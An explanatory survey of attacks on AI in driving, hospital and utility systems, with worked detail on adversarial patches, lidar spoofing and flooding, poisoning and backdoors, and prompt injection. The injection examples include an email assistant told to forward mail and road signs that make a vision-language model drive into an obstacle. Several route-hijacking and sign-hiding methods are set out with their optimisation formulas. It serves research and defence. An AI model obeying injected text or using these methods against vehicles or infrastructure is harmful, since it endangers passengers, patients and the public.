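# Attacks on AI in cars, hospitals and critical infrastructure: what has been demonstrated and what has happened

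## AI in cars, hospitals and utilities, and the ways it can be attacked

In machine learning, engineers fit a program, called a model, to a large set of examples instead of writing out its rules. Models now find lanes and pedestrians in images from a car's cameras, mark suspected bleeding on brain scans, and identify waterworks pumps that are likely to fail. Because a model relies on statistical patterns in its examples, someone can make an input that fits the wrong pattern but looks ordinary to people. An attack on AI is an act meant to make an AI component give a wrong output, take a wrong action or stop working.

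Researchers have been producing such attacks in laboratories for well over a decade. It is harder than it looks to tell whether anyone uses them against real cars, hospitals and utilities.

### What the AI does, and what stands behind it

How much harm a wrong output can do depends on what safeguards can stop it before it has a physical effect. A car with driver assistance uses cameras, and often radar, to find lanes, vehicles and signs, and then steers, accelerates and brakes. The driver has to watch and take over when the software makes a mistake. This safeguard is reasonable in slow traffic but weaker on a motorway, where a car covers thirty metres every second and a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour may need several seconds to react. Automatic emergency braking operates without any action from the driver.

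A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Most models also use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and a detailed map of the streets. Remote staff can advise the car when it gets stuck, but they generally do not drive it. The main protection is that the car goes badly astray only if several sensors and the map are all wrong in the same way. The brakes are conventional and work whatever the software does, but only the software controls when they are applied.

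Hospitals mostly use AI to assist clinicians, who make the final decisions. Image-reading software marks suspicious areas on a scan, or moves an urgent scan up the list, and a radiologist then reads it. Note-taking software records a consultation and uses a language model to draft the note, which the doctor signs. Decision-support software estimates a patient's risk of a condition such as sepsis and raises an alert. A clinician is involved in each case, but errors can still cause harm. A scan that the software wrongly puts at the bottom of the list may wait hours to be read, and a busy doctor may sign a draft with a wrong dose in it. Some software also works without a specialist's review. Since 2018, US regulators have allowed certain programs to report diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the photograph.

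In utilities, AI forecasts demand, looks for early signs of faults, predicts when equipment will need maintenance and suggests settings to operators. The computers and controllers that run the pumps, valves and substations are called operational technology (OT). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies in seven countries, says that predictive models are generally used close to the machinery, while large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are mostly used in business offices. Some controllers also run small models to spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state.

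The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to ensure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual operation. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Utilities may or may not follow this advice. They also have protections that don't use machine learning, such as relief valves, protective relays and shutdown systems with fixed logic. CISA and its partners also warn that operators who rely on AI lose the skill of running the plant without it, and may miss a danger that the AI has missed.

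### Attacks on AI, and three things that resemble them

Suppose four things go wrong at one hospital. Someone alters a scan so that the image-reading software misses a tumour. A criminal uses a language model to write a convincing email, which tricks a nurse into revealing a password. Ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that an attacker can demand payment for unlocking them, locks the hospital's computers, which stops both the image-reading software and the payroll system. Finally, the radiology department buys a new scanner whose images differ slightly from the software's training examples, and the software begins to miss tumours even though nobody has attacked it.

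Only the altered scan is an attack on AI, though a newspaper could run all four cases under a headline about AI and hospital security. In the email case, the attacker uses AI as a tool, and the target may contain none. The ransomware is an ordinary cyberattack on a place that happens to use AI. The new scanner caused an AI failure without any attacker.

Official schemes make some of these distinctions, but none makes all of them. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks*, CISA in 2024 divided the risks to critical infrastructure into attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. The list omits ordinary cyberattacks, presumably because the rest of the agency's work covers them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and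 Technology (NIST), is the standard reference on attacks against models. It excludes conventional cyberattacks on the platforms where AI runs, and flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of guidelines that treat securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate tasks.

The separation matters because evidence about one of these things is easily mistaken for evidence about another. A rise in AI-written phishing emails is bad for hospitals, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can fool the software that reads their scans. A robotaxi that brakes for a shadow has a weakness that an attacker may or may not be able to exploit.

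A network break-in by ordinary means counts as an attack on AI if the intruder then targets the AI, but not if the intruder encrypts everything on the network, including the AI. This distinction can be hard to apply because it depends on the intruder's intent, which investigators often do not know.

### Six kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system (predictive, like an image classifier, or generative, like a chatbot), by the stage of the model's life at which the attacker strikes, and by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. The last of these is the most useful for judging a threat, because it determines whether the attacker can work from the pavement or must first get into a building, a network or a supplier. Of the six kinds of attack that matter for cars, hospitals and utilities, four have standard names in the taxonomy or fall just outside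 its scope. The other two, sensor spoofing and behavioural exploitation, have no entry in its index.

In an *evasion attack*, the attacker changes the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong output. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reproduce the classic example, in which a model labels a photograph of a school bus an ostrich after faint noise is added, though people still see a bus. If x is the picture, f is the model and t is the label the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ for which f(x + δ) = t.

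How the attacker finds δ depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have its internal parameters and can calculate, for every pixel, which way a small change will push the output. In a black-box attack, they don't have the parameters, but they can send the model many slightly different pictures and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than a thousand of these queries. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which means working out the change on a substitute model and then trying it on the target. Transfer attacks succeed more often than one would expect, apparently because models that do the same task learn similar boundaries between categories.

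An evasion attack on a car needs only roadside access, because a sticker on a sign changes what the car's camera sees. Unlike noise added to a digital image, the sticker has to keep working as the car approaches, at varying distances and angles, in changing light and through an imperfect camera. In a hospital, the attacker can't alter a tumour as they could a road sign, so they need access to the network between the scanner and the software, or to the archive where the images are stored. With that access, they can set every pixel exactly. Attacks on a utility's sensor readings work in much the same way.

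*Sensor spoofing* works one step earlier, by feeding a sensor false signals. Most people who encounter it do so through satellite navigation, when someone nearby broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals and a phone's map shows its owner at an airport many miles away. The phone has computed its position correctly from false data. Lidar can also be spoofed. It measures distance by sending out a pulse of light and timing the echo, so an echo after a tenth of a microsecond means an object is 15 metres away. A false echo can therefore make the lidar detect an object where there is none. The attacker needs suitable equipment and must be within radio range or line of sight, but does not need access to the car or its network.

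Both of these attacks leave the model as its makers built it. *Poisoning* corrupts the data or files used to build the model, so that it misbehaves later. Around 2016, according to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to shift what its spam filter, which kept learning from new mail, would accept. Poisoning can also create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a model with a backdoor may read every stop sign correctly except one with a small yellow square on it, which it reads as a speed limit sign. Ordinary testing will not find this unless the testers happen to use a yellow square.

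Poisoning requires access to the supply chain, meaning the training data, the training code or the finished model on its way to the buyer. According to the taxonomy, this makes it difficult to carry out, though attackers can sometimes get that access. Publishers often distribute large image collections as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and change the content there. Industrial intrusion detection systems are another target, because engineers retrain them on the plant's own readings as its behaviour drifts. An attacker who can corrupt those readings during retraining may get the system to accept them as normal. A backdoor is harder still, because someone must plant it during training and someone must show the trigger to the model in use.

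*Prompt injection* is an attack on language models and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text. The attacker places text or images in the material a model reads, so that the model treats them as instructions or trusted facts. For example, a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's messages, one of which contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger, and the assistant forwards them. The flaw is basic to the design because instructions and data reach the model through a single channel, and nothing marks with certainty which is which.

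Prompt injection can require very little access. An attacker who uses the system can type the instructions in directly. Any other attacker must get words into something the model will read, such as a referral letter, a web page, a maintenance log or, if a VLM is helping to drive, a roadside placard. Vassilev and colleagues find that current defences do not fully protect against injection. They suggest that designers assume it will happen wherever a model processes untrusted material, and limit what the model could do if it did.

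An *ordinary computer intrusion that reaches the AI* needs no special knowledge of machine learning, only access to the network or the software supply chain. An attacker with a stolen administrator password can replace the file that holds the model, slow the model until its answers come too late, or flood its operators with false alarms. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to a public index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, and the installer chose it over the real component. According to Smith and Ingram, the package collected usernames, network addresses and the contents of users' home directories, but the same access might have been enough to tamper with a model. In early 2024 investigators found more than a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, a public library of models, where files could run the attacker's code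 when loaded.

Smith and Ingram argue that, for an attacker who already has such access, intrusion is often more practical than the mathematical attacks that fill the academic literature. This seems right, and it makes those attacks look less pressing. It also means that a utility could harden its models against every published form of evasion and still lose control of them through a stolen password.

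The last kind, *behavioural exploitation*, uses a system's correct and known behaviour against it. Driverless cars stop for pedestrians, so a person who stands in front of one can hold it there for as long as they like. The attacker needs to be in the street and to know how the car behaves, as most people in a city with robotaxis now do. Training on better data won't fix this, because the obvious fix would make the car more willing to drive at people.

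### Five stages of realisation

All six kinds of attack are possible in principle. To say that one of them is "real" could mean any of several things, which a scale of five stages keeps apart:

1. Researchers have shown the attack on a research model.
2. Someone has shown it on a product.
3. Someone has used it with intent against a system in service.
4. It has caused physical harm.
5. It recurs.

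In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues list, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a model built to classify signs misread them. The attack is at stage one. It would reach stage two if it worked on a car that people can buy, stage three if someone put up the stickers to mislead passing traffic, and stage four if a car then drove through a junction and hit someone. It would reach stage five if this kept happening.

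An attack that makes the classifier give a wrong answer has succeeded at the component level. To succeed at the system level, it must also change what the whole car does. It can fail to do this because the car may have a map that shows the stop sign, a tracker that retains the sign from a moment ago, or a driver who can see it. Smith and Ingram note that academic attacks are often far from operational conditions and may fail in real-world situations.

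The stages rank cases by seriousness, and a case need not pass through all of them. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that checked faces for several American unemployment offices, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues count these as evasion attacks. The attempts were deliberate and repeated, but nobody was physically hurt. They show that evasion attacks on identity checks already happen, but they are not evidence of attacks on AI that reads road signs.

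Even careful writers can blur the stages. The introduction to the NIST taxonomy mentions altered images that have "caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into lanes going in the opposite direction". A reader could take this as a report of real accidents, but it refers to researchers' experiments. The volume of research is misleading in the same way. The taxonomy reports more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024, but that count measures activity at stages one and two.

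*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) sorts sources on AI threats by whether they list weaknesses, document incidents or describe how adversaries operate. A list of weaknesses can grow for years without anyone attacking a system in use, and incident records may include harm that didn't involve an attacker.

Whether the threat has been realised therefore depends on the kind of attack, the sector and which stage counts as realised. Six kinds of attack and three sectors make eighteen combinations, and there is no reason to expect all of them to have reached the same stage. Some are also easier to observe than others. Bystanders can see and film a crowd around a stationary robotaxi. An altered scan could cause a radiologist to miss a tumour, but radiologists also miss tumours in unaltered scans, so the hospital would have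 little reason to suspect the image.

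## Laboratory attacks on driving systems

Researchers can run the same test with and without an alteration they made, so they avoid the difficulty the hospital has with the altered scan. They have studied attacks on driving systems this way, using stickers, screens, lasers and written signs. The driving software is nearly always research or open-source, which puts the attacks at stage one of the scale, although some of the lidars and language models are commercial products.

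### How the attacker finds the change

Take again a model f and a picture x, and let y be the right answer. During training, engineers measure the model's error with a loss function, L(f(x), y), which is small when the model gives y with confidence and large when it does not. They adjust the model's internal parameters to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture to push the loss up:

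maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

The change δ has one number for each pixel, and ε limits its size so that a person would not notice it. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t minimises L(f(x + δ), t) instead.

Trying changes at random would take far too long. A white-box attacker instead reads each pixel's direction from the gradient of the loss, ∇L. The quickest attack moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

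x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Changing one pixel has almost no effect, but the model adds up hundreds of thousands of these small effects, all pushing in the same direction. A stronger version of the attack takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit.

In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared one-step and ten-step attacks on models that predict a car's path through a junction. The models' input was a list of 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and the ten nearest road users. The attacks could change each number by at most 0.05, or five centimetres for a distance in metres. Without an attack, the predicted end point was off by less than 0.08 metres. The one-step attack increased this error by between 1.8 and 2.9 metres, and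 the ten-step attack by up to nearly 8 metres, more than two lane widths. An attacker at the roadside could not make these changes, because the 97 numbers exist only inside the car's computer.

A printed pattern also has to survive changes of distance, angle and light, and one that is ideal for one picture often fails on the next. The attacker therefore looks for a pattern p that works well on average:

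minimise, over p, E_τ [ L(f(A(x, p, τ)), t) ]

Here τ is one set of viewing conditions, such as 20 metres away in evening light, and A(x, p, τ) is the picture the camera would take of the scene x, with the pattern p in it, under those conditions. E_τ is the average over all the conditions the attacker expects. Researchers call this method expectation over transformations. A program picks some conditions at random, calculates a gradient for each, adjusts the pattern using the average gradient, and repeats this many hundreds of times. The attacker usually drops the limit ε, since a faint pattern would not survive printing, and restricts the pattern to a small area instead. The result is often a garish patch that people can easily see but have no reason to worry about.

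### Stickers, patches and a screen on the back of a car

In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used this kind of averaging to design black and white stickers for a stop sign. They tested the stickers on research classifiers, which only name the sign in a picture, and made a version for YOLO v2, a freely available detector, which must also find the sign in the scene. None of these models came from a car on sale. Wang, Luo and colleagues give the original success rate against the detector as about 63.5% outdoors at distances of up to 30 feet in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). Their own printed copy reached 61.0%, roughly reproducing the original result.

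Carmakers do not publish their models, so an attacker would probably have to design a patch on other models and hope that it also works on the carmaker's. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a single patch against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and adjusted the weight of each during the search so that neither dominated. They then tested the patch on a third detector, SSD, which they had not used in the search. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects present and reports fewer that are absent.

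On a standard collection of everyday photographs, SSD scored 57 when a plain grey patch covered the middle of each object and 32 when the adversarial patch did. The grey patch is the right comparison because any patch hides part of the object. An older patch, designed on one detector alone, had brought SSD down to 37, so the new method improves transfer only modestly. All three detectors are old by the field's standards. Zhu and colleagues show examples of tests in a driving simulator and with printed patches outdoors, but give no success rates for them.

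Most patch attacks try to cause a single mistake. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to control where a car goes. Their system, JackZebra, uses a lead car with a screen on its back and a camera that watches the victim's car behind it. Before the attack, a program prepares five patterns that each make the victim's driving model steer by a particular angle. One part of the program alters the background and the navigation signals to make each pattern fail, and another part improves the pattern until it works despite those changes.

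On the road, the lead car estimates how far the victim is to the side of the attacker's chosen route, l, and how far its heading differs from the direction of that route, Δθ. It then calculates a steering correction:

Δφ = −k₁l − k₂Δθ

where k₁ and k₂ are fixed weights. The screen shows whichever pattern comes closest to producing that correction. This is how an ordinary lane-keeping controller works, except that it is steering somebody else's car.

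Sun and colleagues tested two research driving agents on 39 routes in a simulator, and each agent ended up at the attacker's destination on 34 of them. Both agents followed the screen even though they also received satellite positions and navigation targets. The attack worked less often on longer routes, succeeding in 25 of 26 runs with one junction and 20 of 26 with three. Heavy rain and glare from a low sun disrupted it. A filter that smooths out patch-like areas of the image cut successes from 13 to 9 out of 14, though most of the cars that no longer reached the attacker's destination still covered 98% or 99% of the route to it.

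The attacker in these runs had the victim model's parameters. Sun and colleagues also tried the patterns on models whose parameters they had not used, and these still followed between 79% and 100% of the attacker's route. But those models were closely related to the original, and the test covered only four routes. In a smaller physical test, a toy-sized car instructed to go straight drove around an indoor track behind another car with a phone on its back displaying the patterns. The patterns turned the following car's steering by an average of 20 degrees to the left or 13 to the right, which shows that they still work when a real camera films them on a real screen. The car had no route to follow, so route hijacking has been demonstrated only in simulation.

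### False echoes for lidar

A lidar gives the car a point cloud, a set of positions from which its laser pulses seem to have bounced back. A model then looks for the shapes of vehicles and people in the cloud. Early attackers could not produce enough points to fool the model. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers replayed laser pulses from earlier attacks against Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and never created a false obstacle. A real vehicle seven metres ahead fills a much wider angle and produces many more points than their equipment could imitate.

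The equipment has improved since then. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), the first attacks could inject a few hundred points, while the best can now control about 7,000, or 99% of the points across an 83-degree field of view. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that adds simulated spoofing to recordings from Waymo's cars, reports that another leading device can produce up to 4,200 points in any shape the attacker chooses.

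Erasing a real object from lidar data takes less precision than adding a fake one. A basic lidar cannot distinguish its own laser pulses from an attacker's, so an attacker can flood the receiver with rapid pulses until the true echo is lost among false ones. The affected part of the point cloud becomes close to random noise, and the original scene is very hard to recover. *SLAMSpoof* reports that flooding can remove almost every point across 80 degrees.

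Newer lidars resist some of these attacks, partly because of changes made for another reason. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that manufacturers began to vary the timing of the pulses at random, or to give them a recognisable signature, to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with one another. Random timing makes it harder to create a false car, because the attacker has to know when each pulse will leave. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which describes a new injection attack, says the attack may have limited effect on these sensors.

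Flooding depends less on timing. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) designed an adaptive version that works even against recent lidars with pulse signatures. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (October 2026) still treated adaptive flooding as an unsolved problem, and proposed a chip that marks each shot with random parameters an attacker cannot predict. It therefore seems easier to hide a real pedestrian from current sensors than to make them detect a false one. Hiding a pedestrian is also worse, since a false obstacle mostly makes a car brake.

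Spoofing is also hard to sustain against a moving vehicle because, according to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), it requires precise aiming, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor. Sato and colleagues built a system that tracks the victim's lidar and aims the laser automatically. They tested object removal on an experimental vehicle running open-source driving software, with a human driver, on a private road at night. They kept the speed to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site.

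Removing an object from the lidar data does not necessarily cause a crash. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, the lidar must also outweigh the other sensors when the car combines their data, and the attack must continue with little interruption until the car has planned a path through the missing object.

### Signs that a driving model obeys

Researchers have built driving agents around vision-language models, which answer questions about the scene ("Is there a pedestrian?") and then choose an action. Unlike a conventional detector, which can only misidentify a sign, such a model can also read the sign's text and act on it. An attacker could therefore carry out prompt injection by writing instructions on a sign.

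Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, turned the choice of placard into a search problem. Let π stand for the sign's wording and colours, and let g(xᵢ, π) be street picture number i with the sign in it. The attacker looks for the π that makes the model choose the attacker's action t in as many pictures as possible:

maximise, over π, the number of pictures i for which f(q, g(xᵢ, π)) = t

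where q is the text prompt that the car's software gives the model. This is a black-box attack, though the attacker does need to know q. First a second language model proposes short phrases and learns from the ones that fail. Then a statistical search tries combinations of the best phrases and colours, and concentrates on the regions that score well.

On street pictures that the search had not used, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the attacker's action 82% of the time with a sign and 2% without one. InternVL, a smaller open model, did so 51% of the time with a sign and 33% without, so the sign had much less effect than the 51% suggests. The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. In a version of the test where the attacker wanted the car to go ahead, phrases in plain lettering succeeded 66% of the time with GPT-4o, and optimising the colours raised this to 84%.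 Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could choose a language that most passers-by do not read.

Burbano and colleagues then printed their signs and placed them in front of a small robot car whose way was blocked. GPT-4o recommended driving on in 88% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and in 92.5% when it stood to one side, compared with 4% without a sign. One answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended it because of the sign. These percentages count the model's answers to photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. The model's choices did control a vehicle in a simulator test, where a drone landed on the more dangerous of two roofs in 92% of runs.

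A model that ignored all text in the scene would resist misleading signs, but it would also ignore a sign saying that the road is closed. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, therefore tested seven models on both helpful and misleading text. Most of their tests involved image editing and household tasks. In the editing tests, GPT-4o followed 65% of the helpful messages and 8% of the misleading ones. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading messages but only 4% of the helpful ones, because it could read the text but mostly left it out of its plans. A filter that deleted all embedded instructions stopped every message, helpful or misleading.

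Chang and colleagues propose a defence that splits the work into three calls to the model. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the picture. The second compares them with the user's instruction and with safety rules for the task, and decides whether they are helpful or misleading. The third makes the plan, following the sign if it was judged helpful and the user if it was judged misleading. With this defence, six of the seven models followed at least 90% of the helpful messages, while the seventh, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, followed 38%. All seven followed fewer than 4% of the misleading messages.

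Chang and colleagues tested the defence on driving only with a few edited street photographs. The unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement and drove on past a "Road Closed" sign, but with the defence it handled both correctly. The defence requires two extra calls, made one after the other. If each took half a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel another 14 metres before the system responded. Someone also has to write suitable safety rules for each use. When the attacker altered the image's pixels with full knowledge of the model, misleading instructions still got through between 34% and 56% of the time.

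### When the model is wrong and the car stops anyway

Most experiments with stickers and patches count the images a model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues tested whether the car would run the stop sign. They printed full-size copies of stop signs from the leading published attacks and filmed them from the driver's side of a real road, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They recorded how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance. Then they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, randomly deleting the detector's output to match the measured detection rates. They left the rest of the driving software intact, including the tracker, which keeps a record of objects from one frame to the next.

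The attacks succeeded in 5% to 71% of cases at the component level, with an average of about 45%. None succeeded at the system level, where the car stopped at the line in all ten runs for each combination of attack and speed.

The tracker accounts for most of this. It drops an object only after the detector has missed it for a certain number of consecutive frames, and Wang and colleagues examined settings from 5 to 40 frames. If an attack has an independent 60% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, the chance of 6 consecutive misses is 0.6⁶, or about 5%, and the chance of 40 is 0.6⁴⁰, or roughly one in a billion. Road tests would need to establish whether cars on sale retain signs in a similar way.

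The attack also has to hide the sign until the car is too close to stop, which at 30 mph means within about 15 metres. One of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The 2018 stickers did well at 30 feet, but that is only 9 metres, where the car could not stop in time even if it detected the sign. The highest component-level figure, 71%, overstates the attack's effect because it averages over all the distances, including those beyond 20 metres, where that detector could not find the clean sign either.

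Wang and colleagues then used the same analysis to improve the attack. A sign's size in the picture, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames in which the sign appears at size s is proportional to 1/s². A sign therefore appears in about four times as many frames near a width of 50 pixels as near 100. Earlier attackers had weighted every size equally in their averages, so much of their effort went into close-up views that hardly affect the outcome. When Wang and colleagues weighted each size by how often it appears and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop, the simulated car ran the sign in 10% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector and speed, and in about 70% on average.

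The original result of zero also depended on how the car was set up. With gentler braking and a tracker that forgets sooner, one of the unimproved attacks made the car run the sign in up to half of the runs. A published T-shirt pattern meant to hide pedestrians caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs without any redesign. Deleting detections at random may also favour the car, since real misses probably come in clusters, when the light or the angle is bad, and clusters of misses make a tracker forget. A high attack success rate against one component is therefore little help in predicting whether the car will fail until someone tests the rest of the system.

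Newer designs may have less of this protection. Some driving agents are end-to-end: one large model turns sensor data directly into a planned path or steering commands, with no separate tracker in between. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated three attacks on only the cameras of two such agents: the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing an image stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and faint ghost objects added to the image. An agent's driving score is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, so an agent that finishes half the route and hits one pedestrian scores 50 × 0.5 = 25. In the worst case the attacks lowered the score by 99%, and intermittent interference was enough to cause severe failures. The researchers used a single busy route of 1,130 metres, so the result shows that such a collapse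 is possible but gives little indication of how common it would be.

### What simulators and model cars can show

Researchers can use a simulator to test whether an attack causes a car to misbehave, because they can safely repeat the same drive a hundred times with and without the attack. If the car turns left only when the patch is present, the patch caused the turn. But a simulator includes only the sunlight, rain and camera faults that its programmers put in, and it adds faults of its own. Some of JackZebra's hijackings failed because the simulation software crashed, and others because a virtual street was too narrow for the two cars. The success rate of 34 in 39 therefore applies only to those routes in that simulator and can't be converted into a probability for a real street.

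Wang and colleagues filmed real printed signs and fed the results into a simulator, so their test accounts for how the signs appear on a real camera. The simulated driving software, however, may not resemble what a manufacturer has installed.

Tests on model cars use a real lens, real light and a real motor. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested attacks on small robot cars as they followed a track. Each attack had ten trials of 13 seconds, with 5 seconds without the attack and 8 with it. In most of the attacks, the attacker already had access to the car's software. Overwriting the steering command worked best, moving the steering by 0.72 on the car's own scale. The many-step pixel attack moved it by 0.42. Fake lane lines from a projector, the only attack from outside the car, moved it by 0.27. This ranking fits Smith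 and Ingram's view that an intruder with access to the software has little need for adversarial mathematics.

The pixel attack also cut the number of frames processed by 68.5%, because the car's small computer had to calculate the attack as well as drive. A pattern prepared in advance and stuck to a sign would not have this effect.

These model cars drove at one or two metres per second and had one camera, with no other sensors to check it against. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so with equally hard braking a car at 30 mph needs about 80 times the distance of one at 1.5 metres per second. Tests on model cars can show that a pattern still works after it is printed and filmed, but not whether a full-size car would recover in time.

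Mohan and colleagues used a full-size car, an Audi Q8 with lidar and six cameras, in real traffic. For safety, they did not let the model's predictions control the car, so it drove normally while the predicted path ended up to eight metres from where it should have. Some of these experiments used real cameras, some used real vehicles, and some let the software act on its own mistakes, but hardly any did all three at road speed.

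## Road tests on cars sold to the public

Tests on cars sold to the public include the maker's own camera software, tracker and braking rules, which researchers otherwise have to imitate. The researchers usually cannot see inside the software, so they put up a sign or a marking, drive past it, and note what the dashboard shows or what the car does. An attack that works in such a test has reached stage two of the scale. Few groups have run these tests, and most used only one or two cars.

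### Stickers on the road and pictures on a billboard

The best-known early test used a Tesla Model S. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 report by the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes attempts to make the car miss a real lane line and detect one that wasn't there. The researchers had already broken into the car's computer, so they could feed altered images to the lane detector and read its output. They used this access to find out which markings worked, but an attacker would not need it to put markings on a road.

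The researchers found it hard to hide a lane line from the car. Strong digital noise removed the line from the detector's output, but weaker noise had almost no effect. On a real road, patches around the left line removed it from the car's display, but the researchers thought a driver would notice the patches. They judged the lane recognition robust and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and half-covered lines.

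The researchers then tested whether a detector that finds lines in so little paint would also find lines that weren't there. They put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and the car, which was steering itself, followed them as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane. The report describes a demonstration and gives no success rate, but the attack changed the path of a production car, which few later tests have done.

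A year later, in *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) fooled two commercial systems with pictures of ordinary objects, which they called phantoms. A Tesla Model X braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road. It also stopped in the middle of a road when a stop sign appeared for an eighth of a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard. The Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but does not steer or brake, gave false notifications. The attacks did not require calculating an adversarial pattern, because the camera recorded the picture correctly and the software did not check whether the object was flat.

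The Tesla's radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a projected pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues believe the car braked anyway because its makers preferred stopping needlessly to failing to detect a person. They also built a phantom detector that assesses an object's light, context, surface and depth from the camera image alone. In their tests, it detected 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real objects.

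An early version of the paper, which Security Affairs quoted, argued that earlier kinds of attack had not yet been seen "in the wild" because the attacker had to approach the scene and risked being identified. A drone with a projector, or a hacked billboard, would remove that risk. Phantoms also leave no evidence at the scene. The driver in such an attack would probably report that the car had braked for no reason, so a lack of reported phantom attacks is weak evidence that none have happened.

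### Hiding signs from four models of car

These tests showed that particular attacks worked on particular cars, but not whether published attacks on sign recognition would work on cars in general. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this so far. Ningfei Wang also led the 2023 simulation in which the car stopped at every altered stop sign.

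The team borrowed or rented four 2023 or 2024 cars from leading brands in the US. By agreement with the makers, they do not identify the cars, but they say the four are among these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so the team had five combinations of car and sign type to attack.

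Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that use printed patches to hide a sign from detection models and that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. These were the black and white stickers of 2018, an attack from 2019 called SIB, and one from 2022 called FTE. None of the code had been released, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. They designed each attack once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, with no knowledge of the cars' own models. With five pairs of car and sign, this gave 30 combinations.

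The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. A driver started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph, the speed limit there. The attack counted as a success if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. The team ran every combination three times and checked that each car displayed the unaltered signs every time.

The patches had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for transfer between research models. Both successes involved stop signs and the car that recognised both stop signs and speed-limit signs. The 2018 stickers hid the stop sign in all three runs when designed on Faster R-CNN, as did SIB when designed on YOLOv5. Neither attack hid a speed-limit sign from the same car.

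The published transfer rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed against every car, while the 2018 stickers, which had the lowest rate, 18.9%, worked perfectly against one function. Wang and colleagues could not establish why that function was weaker than the research models. They suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that newer designs take years to reach cars on sale.

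With only three runs per combination, an attack that worked half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. But it would give mixed results three times in four, and none of the 30 combinations did. A given patch therefore seems to work on a given car either nearly always or hardly ever, at least in good light.

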